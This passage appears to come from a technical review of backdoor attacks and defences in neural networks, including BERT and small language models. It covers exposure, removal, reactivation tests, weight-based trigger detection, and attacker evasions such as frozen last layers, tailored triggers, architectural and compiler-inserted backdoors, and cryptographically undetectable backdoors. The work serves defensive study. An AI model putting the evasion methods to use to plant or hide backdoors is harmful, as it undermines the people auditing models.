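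After clean unlearning, ABL failed only on the clean-label attack, where it left an ASR of 94.57%. This failure explains why AWP has the better average. On the other nine attacks, the average ASR after ABL was 1.36% with clean unlearning and 2.38% with AWP. Neural Cleanse had a detection rate of 100% on the clean-label attack after clean unlearning, so ABL's failure there also shows that finding the target label does not guarantee a usable trigger.

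The exposure metric would have misled the defender here, since AWP had its lowest score on the clean-label attack. A technique can keep ASR high and CA low while distorting a property the next tool relies on, such as the shape of the trigger or the entropy of clean blends. It would make more sense to compare exposure techniques by the result of the whole defence than by a score for the exposed model alone.

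Li and colleagues also tested clean unlearning with Recover-Pruning on larger photographs, using 20 ImageNet classes and a ResNet-50. Over five attacks, the average attack success rate fell from 91.89% to 10.08%, and clean accuracy fell from 78.98% to 75.09%. ANP without exposure left an attack success rate of 24.63% and a clean accuracy of 65.89%.

### Whether the backdoor stays gone

A low ASR after removal may only mean that the backdoor is dormant. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests repaired networks with two attacks that try to reactivate it. In the retuning attack, the attacker fine-tunes the repaired network for a few epochs on data containing a small number of poisoned samples. Clean networks largely resist this, so if the backdoor returns quickly, that suggests part of it was still there.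 In the query-based attack, the attacker cannot change the weights but sends inputs to the network and uses its outputs to work out a perturbation for each image.

The tests covered ten attacks on CIFAR-10, and the defender had clean data equal to 5% of the training set. They included reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP) but not its successor, Recover-Pruning. Both methods start with clean unlearning.

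| Defence | CA (%) | ASR after the defence (%) | ASR after retuning (%) | ASR after the query-based attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.32 | 97.00 | – | – |
| RNP | 84.59 | 27.22 | 52.98 | 44.84 |
| ANP | 86.34 | 17.07 | 51.35 | 44.99 |
| SAU | 84.42 | 10.83 | 77.73 | 45.74 |
| BI-BAU | 84.18 | 3.91 | 12.48 | 5.75 |
| Fine-tuning with the real trigger | 87.35 | 0.44 | 10.04 | 1.47 |

The averages for RNP don't show how much its results differed between BadNets and ISSBA. On BadNets, ASR was 0.66% after the defence and only 1.66% after retuning, so the removal lasted. On ISSBA, which gives each image its own trigger, ASR was lower at first, at 0.40%, but rose to 92.50% after retuning and 76.80% after the query-based attack. A defender who measured ASR only just after the defence would have concluded that the ISSBA backdoor was removed more thoroughly than the BadNets one.

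Zhu and colleagues offer a theory of what lasting removal requires. They treat the normal task, the backdoor and the removal as three tasks that the network learns in sequence. Removal is complete if the final network gives the same outputs, on both clean and triggered inputs, as one that never had the backdoor. Using a linear approximation of the network, they derive that the removal step has to move the weights directly against the change that the backdoor made, and at right angles to the change that the normal task made.

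In a network with only two weights, the first for the normal task and the second for the backdoor, normal training might move the weights from (0, 0) to (3, 0), and adding the backdoor might move them to (3, 2). Removing the backdoor completely would take a step of (0, −2). Clean unlearning might instead move the weights to (−1, 2), and training on correctly labelled images would then return them to (3, 2), with the backdoor intact. In this example, exposure followed by recovery on clean images can remove a backdoor only if the two tasks overlap, and the recovery step becomes less effective against the backdoor as exposure separates the tasks more completely.

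The method that Zhu and colleagues built on this theory, called BI-BAU, creates stand-ins for the missing triggered images. It repeats two steps:

1. Alter clean images so that the original backdoored network misclassifies them, while the partly repaired network still gives the correct labels.
2. Train the partly repaired network to give the altered images their correct labels, with penalties that protect the weights the normal task depends on.

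One version steers the altered images towards the target label, which an exposed model could supply. The version in the table needs no label and did slightly better on these networks, so the older defences apparently didn't fall short because they lacked the target label. BI-BAU still lowered CA by about six points, and the SIG backdoor returned with an ASR of 33.77% after retuning.

Even fine-tuning with the real trigger did not always remove a backdoor permanently. A backdoor triggered by reflections in glass returned with an ASR of 70.80% after retuning. Either part of it had survived or the network relearned it very easily, and retuning cannot distinguish between these explanations.

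A network's internal activations also do not reliably show whether a repair has removed the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues measured how closely a repaired network's activations resembled those of the backdoored one, on a scale from 0 to 1. For BadNets, the score was 0.62 after ANP and 0.17 after SAU, which suggests that SAU removed much more of the backdoor. Yet retuning brought ASR back to 96.90% after SAU and only 3.60% after ANP.

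### Detection without altering the model

Two studies from 2026 look for a backdoor directly in a model's weights. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, by Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), presents DFBScanner, which reads only the last layer of an image classifier and needs no images. That layer computes a score for each class i:

z_i = w_i · f(x) + b_i

where f(x) is the list of features from the earlier layers, w_i the weights for the class and b_i its bias. For a triggered training image x_b with target label t, the gradient of the loss with respect to the target's weights is

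∂L/∂w_t = (p_t − 1) f(x_b)

where p_t is the probability that the network gives to the target. Since p_t is below 1, each training step adds a small multiple of the triggered image's features to w_t. Over many steps, the target's weights can come to look different from those of the other classes.

An earlier detector used only the average weight of each class and caught 64% of backdoored models in tests by Yu and colleagues. In some backdoored networks, the bias grows instead, or the spread of the weights changes while their average stays normal. DFBScanner therefore uses 62 measures built from quantities such as the average weight, the length of the weight vector and the bias. It averages a chosen subset of these measures into one score per class, then uses cosine similarity to compare the list of scores with the average list from clean models.

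Suppose the clean average for four classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and the suspect's scores are (0.2, 0.2, 0.9, 0.2). Their similarity is 0.78. If the threshold is 0.9, the defender flags the model and takes the third class as the target label.

On 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models, DFBScanner caught 97.17% of the backdoors and raised false alarms on 0.95% of the clean models, in about a millisecond per model. Neural Cleanse caught about 58%, based on the paper's figures for each dataset, which do not match its printed total of 45.33%. On the full benchmark, with 382 clean models, DFBScanner's false-alarm rate was 4.19%, which is probably a better guide than the 0.95%. Its detection rate also varied by network, and on CIFAR-10 it was 100% for ResNet-18 but only 66% for a small six-layer network.

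Detection is fast only after a good deal of preparation. Yu and colleagues trained 160 clean and 864 backdoored models to choose the measures and thresholds. They also tried a version without these reference models, in which the defender looks for outliers in a batch of downloaded models with the same architecture and training data. This version doesn't work for someone who has only a single unfamiliar model. With one to three backdoored models in each batch, it missed at most three in total and raised at most one false alarm.

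An attacker can also avoid leaving traces in the last layer by copying that layer from a clean model and freezing it while training the backdoor into the earlier layers. DFBScanner then detected only 11.7% of the backdoors on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on traffic signs, although the attacks lost eight or nine points of ASR. Exposure does not rely on traces in the last layer, so it might still work on these models, but Yu and colleagues did not test this.

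DFBScanner names a target label but does not recover the trigger. For small language models, Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovers part of the trigger without running the suspect model at all. The defender needs the public model that the suspect started from and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it. For each word or word piece k in the vocabulary, the method measures

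σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW x[k]‖

over the matrices that read the input of a given layer. ΔW is the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a trusted reference, and x[k] is the layer's usual input for k, taken from the public model. A large value means that fine-tuning changed how the layer responds to k.

The raw values are almost useless because fine-tuning tends to affect the same words whatever the task. The raw values of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore subtracts each word's average value among clean models and divides by the standard deviation. If "the" has a raw value of 9.0, a clean average of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, it scores 0.5. If "ledger" has a raw value of 5.0, a clean average of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, it scores 6 and ranks far higher.

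In the main tests, the backdoor made a model agree with a user's wrong answer whenever the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two model families, the top-ranked candidate was part of the real trigger. For "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 possibilities.

The method failed on all 16 models in which the attacker had kept the backdoor out of the early layers and filled those layers with harmless changes. It also failed when the attacker trained the model to keep the trigger's score low, and this training did not weaken the attack. Khilar tested no model above 0.5 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger models in general use.

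Knowing even one piece of the trigger can make it unnecessary to remove the backdoor from the model. In six models, deleting the recovered piece from every prompt reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 5% and left clean accuracy at 88%. Editing the weights to make the models ignore the piece left ASR at 10%. In a related test on 17 models, one epoch of fine-tuning on clean data left ASR at 99%.

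However, traces in the weights do not prove that a backdoor works. One of Khilar's models had completely lost its backdoor during further training, yet the method still ranked the trigger first. Conversely, ASR was still 97% after all the weights the method examines were reset to their original values, so the backdoor did not depend on those traces. Exposure has the advantage of examining behaviour, but it also changes that behaviour. The surest check on a candidate trigger, however it was found, is to try it on the unmodified suspect model.

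## Differences between architectures and between images and text

Most of the exposure results so far come from ResNet-18, a convolutional network, applied to small photographs. Language models and many recent image models are instead transformers, which split their input into tokens (pieces of words or patches of an image). A transformer's attention heads and MLP layers update a list of numerical features for each token.

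Clean unlearning and confusion fine-tuning need only a loss and its gradient, so a defender can run them on a transformer by changing little more than the learning rate. Weight perturbation, pruning and the masks in Recover-Pruning act on chosen parts of a network, so the defender has to decide which parts of a transformer to use in place of convolutional filters.

### What to perturb, mask or prune in a transformer

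Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) changes the scale and shift of each BatchNorm channel, but standard transformers have no BatchNorm. BERT and the usual vision transformers use LayerNorm, which also has a learned scale and shift for each feature, so the nearest equivalent is to perturb those. BERT-base has 25 LayerNorm layers with 768 features each, so there are 38,400 scales and shifts to search over.

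The match is loose, though, because a BatchNorm scale controls the output of one filter, whereas a LayerNorm scale controls a feature that many heads or MLP neurons take as input. Turning up a LayerNorm scale therefore cannot single out one backdoor neuron. A closer equivalent would multiply the output of each head and each MLP neuron by its own factor 1 + δ. The next LayerNorm would not cancel this change, because it normalises all of a token's features together.

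Many recent language models have no shifts or biases. In the earlier example of a dormant backdoor neuron, the search activated the neuron partly by weakening its negative bias, which it could not do in these models.

The detector IBD-PSC multiplies BatchNorm parameters by 1.5, but doing the same to the last LayerNorm in a typical vision transformer hardly ever changes the predicted class. That LayerNorm feeds straight into the layer that computes the class scores, so enlarging its scale and shift multiplies every score by 1.5, apart from a constant. The defender would have to enlarge earlier layers to lower clean accuracy.

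Masks raise the question of coarseness again. Reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP) works because one mask value controls a whole filter, which in ResNet-18 usually means between 576 and 4,608 weights. BERT-base offers these options:

| Part of BERT-base | Number of parts | Weights in each part |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head | 144 | About 197,000 |
| MLP neuron | 36,864 | About 1,500 |
| LayerNorm feature | 19,200 | 2 (a scale and a shift) |

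MLP neurons are the natural counterpart of filters in size. Li and colleagues instead applied their mask to the LayerNorm layers and did not compare the alternatives.

Exposure pruning ranks neurons by their activity on clean data. An idle neuron in ResNet-18 outputs zero, but neurons in BERT can also have small negative outputs, and in many newer language models the outputs can be strongly negative. The defender should therefore rank neurons by the absolute value of their outputs. The method of averaging over tokens also matters, because a neuron that responds to one word in fifty has a low average even if the answer depends on that word.

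Attention heads are never inactive in the same sense, because each head's attention weights always add up to 1. A defender could rank heads by output size, or by how strongly the clean loss depends on them, as Chapagain and colleagues did for removal, and then prune the most important heads and MLP neurons.

### Wrong labels on five kinds of network

Fine-tuning on wrong labels has the broadest evidence across architectures. Xie and colleagues tested BaDExpert on these networks:

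| Network | Dataset | Attacks | Average AUROC (%) | Learning rate for wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 99.5 | 10⁻⁴ |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 98.3 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 98.5 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 2 | About 100 | 10⁻⁴ |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 1 | 100 | 10⁻⁴ |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | ImageNet | 2 | 100 | 10⁻⁶ |

The first three rows cover the same eight attacks. Switching from ResNet-18 to another convolutional network lowered the score by about one point, and the lowest score on any single attack was 96.7%, for Dynamic on VGG-16. For ImageNet, the defender had about 6,000 clean images, or six per class.

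The ImageNet results look perfect but come from few attacks, some of which may be easy. The attack on ResNet-101 replaces a small part of a finished network with a ready-made backdoor, so from the start the backdoor is largely separate from the normal task. Both attacks on the transformer, one using a patch and the other a blended image, fine-tune a clean pretrained model on poisoned data. A backdoor added this late may be easier to separate from the normal task than one learned from scratch, though Xie and colleagues did not test this.

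No single learning rate is a safe default. The rate for the transformer was a hundred times lower than for ResNet-18, while the rate for one attack on ResNet-110 was 10⁻², ten thousand times the transformer's. On ResNet-18, a rate only ten times too high erased the backdoor along with the normal task, so a defender who reused the ResNet-18 setting on a transformer might destroy the backdoor they were trying to expose.

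Xie and colleagues plotted how CA and ASR changed during this training for ResNet-18 and VGG-16, but not for the transformer. The transformer's AUROC is therefore the only evidence that its exposed copy kept the backdoor, and much of that score could come from the normally fine-tuned model in the detector.

### Clean unlearning on BERT

Li and colleagues applied clean unlearning followed by Recover-Pruning to BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters. They used six attacks on each of four datasets: SST-2 and IMDB (film reviews), Twitter posts, and AG's News (news stories in four topics). The attacker poisoned 10% of the training data.

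They compared the method with fine-tuning on 500 clean samples and with ONION, a filter that leaves the model alone and cleans up the text. ONION looks for words that make a text much less predictable to a language model and deletes them. These are the attack success rates that remained, averaged over the four datasets:

| Attack | Trigger | ONION (%) | Fine-tuning (%) | Recover-Pruning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
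| BadNet-RW | The token "cf" | 27.5 | 25.1 | 14.0 |
| RIPPLE | The token "cf" | 28.6 | 22.2 | 16.8 |
| Layer-wise poisoning | The token "cf" | 26.9 | 58.1 | 34.8 |
| SOS | Three ordinary words | 20.6 | 16.3 | 12.5 |
| BadNet-SL | An inserted sentence | 89.6 | 25.9 | 17.7 |
| Syntactic | A grammatical structure | 93.8 | 36.9 | 26.8 |

Recover-Pruning has the best average on five of the six attacks, mostly because it works moderately well on all of them, while ONION fails on triggers that read like normal language. Recover-Pruning did worse than ONION in 6 of 24 individual tests. The largest gaps were on layer-wise poisoning, an attack that trains the backdoor into the weights layer by layer. The attack success rate on SST-2 was 41.47% with Recover-Pruning and 16.17% with ONION, and on IMDB it was 38.24% with Recover-Pruning and 14.01% with ONION.

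Three of the attacks use the same trigger. ONION, which works only on the text, had almost the same results on all three. Recover-Pruning, however, left an ASR more than twice as high on layer-wise poisoning as on BadNet-RW, so the way the attacker planted the backdoor made a large difference to its results.

The average ASR after Recover-Pruning ranged from 16.98% to 24.09% across the text datasets, compared with 1.65% on CIFAR-10. This comparison exaggerates the difference between text and images. In a two-class task, every misclassified negative review is labelled positive, which counts towards ASR, so a model with no backdoor and 90% accuracy would still have an ASR of about 10%. With K classes and evenly spread mistakes, the expected ASR of a model with no backdoor is (1 − CA)/(K − 1).

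| Dataset | Classes | CA after removal (%) | ASR after removal (%) | ASR expected from ordinary mistakes (%) | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 91.36 | 1.65 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| ImageNet subset | 20 | 75.09 | 10.08 | 1.3 | 8.8 |
| SST-2 | 2 | 88.67 | 24.09 | 11.3 | 12.8 |
| IMDB | 2 | 90.94 | 21.93 | 9.1 | 12.9 |
| Twitter | 2 | 93.51 | 16.98 | 6.5 | 10.5 |
| AG's News | 4 | 91.09 | 18.67 | 3.0 | 15.7 |

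The excess is still largest for text, but the ImageNet subset is much closer to the text datasets than to CIFAR-10. Part of the apparent difference between images and text may therefore be a difference between CIFAR-10 and harder data. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern within images in *BackdoorBench*, where most defences did clearly worse on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, than on three simpler datasets.

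There is less evidence about the exposure step. Li and colleagues report that unlearning lowered CA and left ASR largely unchanged for four of the attacks on SST-2 and IMDB. This is weak evidence because both datasets have only two classes. If the target label is "positive", a model that misclassifies every negative review has an ASR of 100% even without a backdoor. AG's News would have been a better test because it has four classes.

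The four attacks also do not include layer-wise poisoning or the syntactic trigger, the two attacks on which Recover-Pruning did worst. It is therefore unclear whether exposure failed on them or only the recovery step did.

### Why text may be harder

No experiment has isolated the cause, so the following explanations are conjecture.

The mask may be in the wrong place, because a LayerNorm feature carries information for many parts of the network. Turning it down may therefore weaken a backdoor without removing it. Repeating the test with a mask on MLP neurons would show whether the mask's location matters.

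Unlearning may also change BERT's early layers too little. BERT learns general language features in pretraining, before it is trained to classify reviews, so gradient ascent could ruin the classification by changing mainly the layers near the output. A backdoor in the early layers would then look much like the ordinary language features there, which would explain the poor results on layer-wise poisoning. Fine-tuning on clean data had the same difficulty and left that attack with an ASR of 99.34% on SST-2.

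Syntactic triggers may violate the separability assumption, since the model needs grammar for its normal task. The rewriting can also change what a sentence means. Li and colleagues give the example of a review that praises a film as original although it "rips off many of its ideas". The triggered version reads "Even if it turns out a lot of his ideas, he'll be original". A clean model could easily misclassify such sentences, and the researchers would count some of those mistakes as successful attacks.

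The tools used after exposure are also harder to apply to text. STRIP adds images together pixel by pixel, and Neural Cleanse adjusts a trigger in tiny steps, but there is no word halfway between "film" and "cf". BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, so there are about 27 trillion possible three-token triggers. On text, Li and colleagues tested only removal, so their work doesn't show whether exposing a language model's backdoor makes the trigger easier to find.

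### A backdoor as a direction in weight space

Transformers do not always mix the backdoor with the normal task. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) gives evidence that a backdoor can occupy a separate direction in the weight space of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The researchers poisoned 3% of the training images for CLIP's image encoder, a vision transformer, and kept the text encoder fixed.

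To find the direction, they fine-tuned the backdoored model further on 2,000 triggered images with the attacker's label. This strengthens the backdoor, and the change in the weights shows where it lies:

τ = θ_after − θ_backdoored

They then subtracted a multiple of this change from the backdoored model:

θ_repaired = θ_backdoored − α·τ

A backdoored network with one weight for the normal task and one for the backdoor might have weights (3, 2). Further training on triggered images might move them to (3.1, 2.5), a change of (0.1, 0.5). Subtracting four times this change from (3, 2) gives (2.6, 0), which removes the backdoor and slightly damages the normal task.

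The real results look similar. On ImageNet with a BadNets trigger, the attack success rate fell from 93.56% to 1.96% and clean accuracy fell from 67.23% to 63.85%. Across three datasets and three attacks, the repaired models had an attack success rate of at most 2% and kept about 97% of their clean accuracy. A direction found on an ImageNet model also worked on models trained on other datasets with the same trigger, even when the target label differed.

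To test separability more directly, the researchers split the total change from pretraining into a trigger part and a remainder. A model with only one part mostly agreed with the full model on the corresponding inputs. Pretrained CLIP with only the trigger part added is close to an exposed model, but it keeps the general abilities CLIP had before the attack.

The CLIP result is more favourable to exposure than the 2026 study of LLaVA by Yang and colleagues, in which the odd direction did little without the rest of the fine-tuning. The LLaVA backdoor was in a small adapter and had to influence written answers, whereas the CLIP backdoor only had to change an image's class. The two teams also defined their directions differently, so the results may not conflict. In the CLIP study, the defender needs triggered images or a good reconstruction of the trigger, information that exposure is supposed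 to help find.

### Depth, capacity and detection

The final report of the IARPA programme covers the widest range of models. Reese and colleagues conclude that methods based on weight statistics did best on small models and became much less effective on large, complex ones, where the traces of a backdoor were no longer statistically significant. Searching for the trigger took more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models. Neural Cleanse also searches for the trigger, so running it on an exposed model might scale well too, but Li and colleagues tried this only on ResNet-18.

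A small experiment in the report suggests how spare capacity could hide a backdoor. It used toy networks with six hidden layers of eight neurons that sorted dots into two classes. For each layer, the researchers recorded which neurons had a positive output, calling each on-off pattern a state, and computed

D = Σ q_i log₂ q_i − log₂(m/n)

where q_i is the share of a class's examples that produce state i, m is the number of classes and n is the number of possible states. A high D means that the class uses little of the layer's capacity. Eight neurons allow 256 states. If a class uses eight of them equally often, D is −3 + 7 = 4, and if a trojan raises this to 16 states, D falls to 3.

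With 20 neurons in the layer, the same change would lower D only from 16 to 15. If ordinary variation between models grows with D, the trojan becomes harder to notice in a wider layer. Even in the toy networks, training the same model again changed D by up to about 0.46, while a trojan in a complicated spiral pattern changed it by only about 0.03.

There is less evidence on depth. The last layers of the toy networks carried less information about trojans than the earlier ones. In a comparison of one clean and three backdoored ResNet-101 networks, the backdoored networks differed from the clean one mostly in the early layers. Two of the three had photo filters as triggers, which change the colours of the whole image, so an early effect is not surprising. Still, a defender who prunes or perturbs only the late layers could miss such a backdoor.

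Reese and colleagues also found that methods for images often failed on language and took substantial work to adapt. They describe backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem, because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

### Combinations without tests

This table shows how many attacks Li and colleagues and Xie and colleagues used to test each exposure technique on each kind of model:

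| Technique | Convolutional image networks | Vision transformers | BERT | Large generative models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean unlearning | 10 | None | 6 | None |
| Fine-tuning on wrong labels | 12 | 2 | None | None |
| Pruning of active neurons | 10 | None | None | None |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 10 | None | None | None |

BackdoorBench would be a good way to fill some of the gaps. Wu and colleagues ran 11,492 pairings of attacks and defences on four architectures: a ResNet, a VGG network, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer. Their code includes RNP and adversarial neuron pruning, but it measures how well defences remove backdoors and does not score exposed models. ConvNeXt would be especially informative because it combines convolutional filters with LayerNorm. If AWP worked on the ResNet but failed on ConvNeXt, the missing BatchNorm would be a likely reason. If it failed only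 on the transformer, attention would be a more likely explanation.

The gap matters most for large generative models. The pruning and noise experiments on language models did not target the normal task the way exposure does, and Locphylax, which plants known backdoors, deliberately preserves that task.

Exposure may also be harder to define for these models. A backdoored classifier only has to output one label, which it can still do after losing everything else. A backdoor that makes a chatbot write harmful instructions depends on the chatbot's ability to write, so unlearning that ability would probably disable the attack too. A defender might do better to make the model unlearn something narrower, such as refusing harmful requests or answering a certain kind of question correctly, while keeping its command of language. But the defender would then have to guess what the backdoor does.

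## What each technique assumes about the attacker, and attacks that break the assumption

Each technique for exposing a backdoor assumes something about how the attacker built it. In most experiments so far, the attackers did not plan for these techniques. An attacker who does can try to build a backdoor that violates the assumption.

| Technique | Assumption about the attacker | What breaks it | Evidence |
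|---|---|---|---|
| Clean unlearning | The backdoor keeps working while the normal task decays, and clean images drift to one target label | A backdoor that depends on the normal task, or one with many target labels | Indirect: reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP), which starts with clean unlearning, left an ASR of 99.48% on a clean-label attack called Narcissus |
| Confusion fine-tuning | The backdoor outlasts a little training on wrong labels | The same, or a trigger chosen to have little effect on the exposed model | BaDExpert's AUROC fell from an average of 99.0% to 87.0% on an attack tailored to it |
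| Pruning of active neurons | The backdoor does not use the neurons that clean images activate most | A backdoor in busy neurons | Indirect: a 2018 attack designed to evade pruning moved a backdoor into neurons that clean images use |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | A limited change to the weights activates the backdoor before it ruins everything else | A backdoor spread over weights that the normal task needs | Indirect: adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), which uses a similar perturbation, left an ASR of 97.52% on Narcissus |
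| All four | The backdoor is in the weights | A backdoor in the network's structure | One such backdoor kept an ASR of 96.2% after a full reset and retraining |
| All four | A detector can find some difference between a backdoored model and a clean one | A backdoor hidden in weights that look random | Proved for very simple networks, conjectured for modern ones |
| All four | The model under test behaves like the model in use | Harmful behaviour that compression activates | Pruning raised the ASR of some language models from below 10% to above 90% |

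### Backdoors that depend on the normal task

Suppose a network gives every picture of a cat a "cat" signal of 6, and the backdoor passes this signal on to the "dog" score when the trigger is present. If exposure reduces the cat signal to 0, the backdoor has no signal to pass on and the trigger stops working, so the defender loses the evidence of the backdoor along with the normal task.

Xie and colleagues tested BaDExpert, their detector based on wrong labels, against several attacks of this kind and some other ways to evade it:

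| Attack | What is unusual about it | ASR without defence (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaCT | The trigger works only on certain source classes | 99.3 | 97.5 |
| Adaptive-Blend | Some triggered training images keep their correct labels | 85.4 | 99.6 |
| Adaptive-Patch | The same, with patches as triggers | 99.4 | 99.2 |
| All-to-all | The output depends on the true class | 89.1 | 95.5 |
| Natural backdoor | A clean model learned the shortcut from ordinary data | 99.2 | 92.3 |
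| Low opacity | The trigger is fainter in use than in training | 51.6 | 98.4 |
| Tailored to BaDExpert | The attacker chooses a trigger that the backdoor expert barely responds to | 73.5 | 87.0 |

The two adaptive attacks hardly affected the detector. It did slightly better on Adaptive-Blend than on the ordinary Blend attack (99.2%). Keeping some correct labels apparently does not make a backdoor depend on the normal task enough to hinder detection.

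The AUROC of 95.5% on the all-to-all attack is more surprising. In this attack, the trigger moves each image to the class before its own, so a cat (class 3) becomes a bird (class 2). BaDExpert's wrong labels shift classes in the opposite direction, training the expert to classify a cat as a deer (class 4). If the backdoor subtracted one from the class the network recognised, the expert would classify a triggered cat as a cat, while the original model would classify it as a bird. The two models would disagree, and the detector would accept the image. The high AUROC suggests that the backdoor works differently, or that such gentle training leaves most of it intact.

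Natural backdoors should be a hard case because the shortcut consists of features the network learned for its normal task. BaDExpert still reached 92.3%, so even these shortcuts partly remained after the network was made to forget that task.

The tailored attack did the most damage. It exploits the small change that exposure makes to the backdoor, which means some triggers still fool the original model but have less effect on the expert. It does not tie the backdoor to the normal task. Even the Dynamic attack, on which the AUROC was 99.1%, got one triggered input in six past the detector, so the tailored attack probably evades it much more often. But the tailored trigger worked only 73.5% of the time even without a defence, compared with 100% for the ordinary BadNets trigger. A defender could make the attack harder by training several experts with different wrong labels, because the attacker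 would then need one trigger that evades them all.

Removal methods have the same problem. In June 2026, Zhu and colleagues tested their method, BI-BAU, against stronger versions of Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, in which the attacker also makes the network's internal features for triggered images resemble those of the target class.

| Attack | CA before (%) | CA after BI-BAU (%) | ASR before (%) | ASR after BI-BAU (%) |
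|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive-Blend | 90.64 | 82.84 | 84.90 | 2.50 |
| Adaptive-Patch | 90.73 | 80.45 | 88.00 | 14.90 |
| Adaptive-Blend, coupled | 92.46 | 74.76 | 81.40 | 2.30 |
| Adaptive-Patch, coupled | 92.26 | 74.75 | 92.20 | 9.60 |

BI-BAU still removed most of the backdoor, and retuning on a few poisoned samples brought the average ASR back to only 7.70%. But clean accuracy (CA) fell by 17.61 points on average, about twice the loss for the ordinary versions. A model that loses that much accuracy may be useless, so the attacker gains something even when the defence works. Zhu and colleagues concede that an attack with even tighter coupling might get past their method.

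They also argue that older defences fail when the backdoor and the normal task change a network's weights in similar directions, as with SIG, Narcissus and an attack that uses reflections as triggers. RNP's results fit this argument for SIG and Narcissus, where it left ASRs of 71.91% and 99.48%, but not for the reflection attack, where it left only 4.04%. It also left 73.50% on Adaptive-Patch, which BaDExpert detected almost perfectly. BaDExpert has the easier task because it needs only a difference in confidence. Less overlap between the backdoor and the normal task may therefore be needed to prevent removal than to prevent exposure, although the two groups' versions of Adaptive-Patch had different ASRs to begin with (99.4% against 88.0%).

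### Backdoors in the network's structure

An attacker can build a backdoor into the network's structure instead of its weights. The simplest version is an extra branch that outputs zero on ordinary inputs and overrides the prediction when it detects the trigger. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey of such attacks, cites a study in which Langford and colleagues reset all the weights and retrained the networks on clean ImageNet images. The attack success rate of an ordinary BadNets backdoor fell below 2%, while that of the architectural backdoor was still 96.2%. The branch consists of fixed operations, so it has no learned weights for retraining to correct.

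For the same reason, perturbing or pruning weights may not reach the branch. Childress and colleagues report that fine-grained pruning can disable a simple branch with a single path, but not a backdoor whose parts are spread over several layers.

An isolated branch satisfies the separability assumption better than most backdoors do. Gradient ascent on clean images could ruin the normal task and leave the branch untouched, which would give the low CA and high ASR that exposure aims for. But a defender without the trigger might still see nothing unusual, because a branch that outputs exactly zero on clean images cannot shift their predictions towards the target label. It also provides no gradient for the recovery step of RNP. This is the t = 0 case in the two-feature model of clean unlearning. BaDExpert might do better, because it compares the predictions of the exposed copy and the original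 model when a triggered input arrives. Some of the more sophisticated backdoors in the survey slightly bias the output even without the trigger, and exposure might make that bias easier to see. These are predictions from how the methods work, and they need testing.

The direct remedy is to compare the network's structure with the architecture the supplier promised, but in a user study by Langford and colleagues, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added part.

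The attacker may also add the backdoor after the defender has finished checking. ImpNet, one of the attacks in the survey, inserts it through the compiler, the program that converts a finished network into code for a particular device. The network the defender examined is clean, so there is no backdoor in it to expose. The defender also has to inspect the compiled version, which may not allow further training.

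It is unclear how common architectural backdoors are outside research. The security company Protect AI scanned 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and reported about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious findings in 51,700 models. Some of these models contain structures that look like architectural backdoors, but Childress and colleagues know of no public analysis showing that anyone can trigger them.

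### Undetectable backdoors, proved and conjectured

Cryptographers call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored network from a clean one. In the strongest version, this holds even if the algorithm has access to all the weights. Such a backdoor would also evade exposure methods, because altering a copy of the model and running a detector on it is an efficient algorithm too.

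Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that these backdoors exist in one narrow setting. Their network has a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative, and its hidden weights are random and untrained. In a clean network, the weights g of each hidden unit come from a standard normal distribution. In the backdoored network, they vary more along one secret direction ν:

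clean: g ~ N(0, I)

backdoored: g ~ N(0, I + θνν^T)

Here I is the identity matrix, ν is a vector of length 1 with few non-zero entries, and θ is the size of the extra variance. A defender who knew ν could measure the variance along it and check whether it was 1 or 1 + θ. Without ν, the defender has to search for it. If ν has 10 non-zero entries out of 1,000, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to place them. The proof assumes, roughly, that no shortcut makes this search feasible. This assumption, called the hardness of sparse PCA, rests on an unproved conjecture about finding hidden groups in random graphs. Relying on unproved assumptions is normal in cryptography.

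Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, extend the idea to a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer that they trained in the usual way. The proof does not carry over to these networks, because their weights are neither random nor independent. The backdoor's direction isn't random either, since it approximates one the network already uses to tell the source class from the target class. Eggen and colleagues conjecture that, for suitable settings, no practical test can find the change. They argue that training itself leaves many strong directions in the weights, so a detector would raise too many false alarms. They do not know how small θ has to be for the conjecture to hold, and they assume the defender cannot train clean models for comparison.

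Their review of related work helps to show how much of this is proved:

| Networks | Status |
|---|---|
| One hidden layer of random ReLU units | Proved, if sparse PCA is hard |
| Networks that the attacker converts into Boolean circuits and back | Theoretical construction, with no demonstration on a practical network |
| Pretrained classifiers with random noise in their weights | Proved only in comparison with a clean model that has the same kind of noise |
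| ResNet-18 and vision transformer with ordinary training | Conjectured, with experiments against existing defences |

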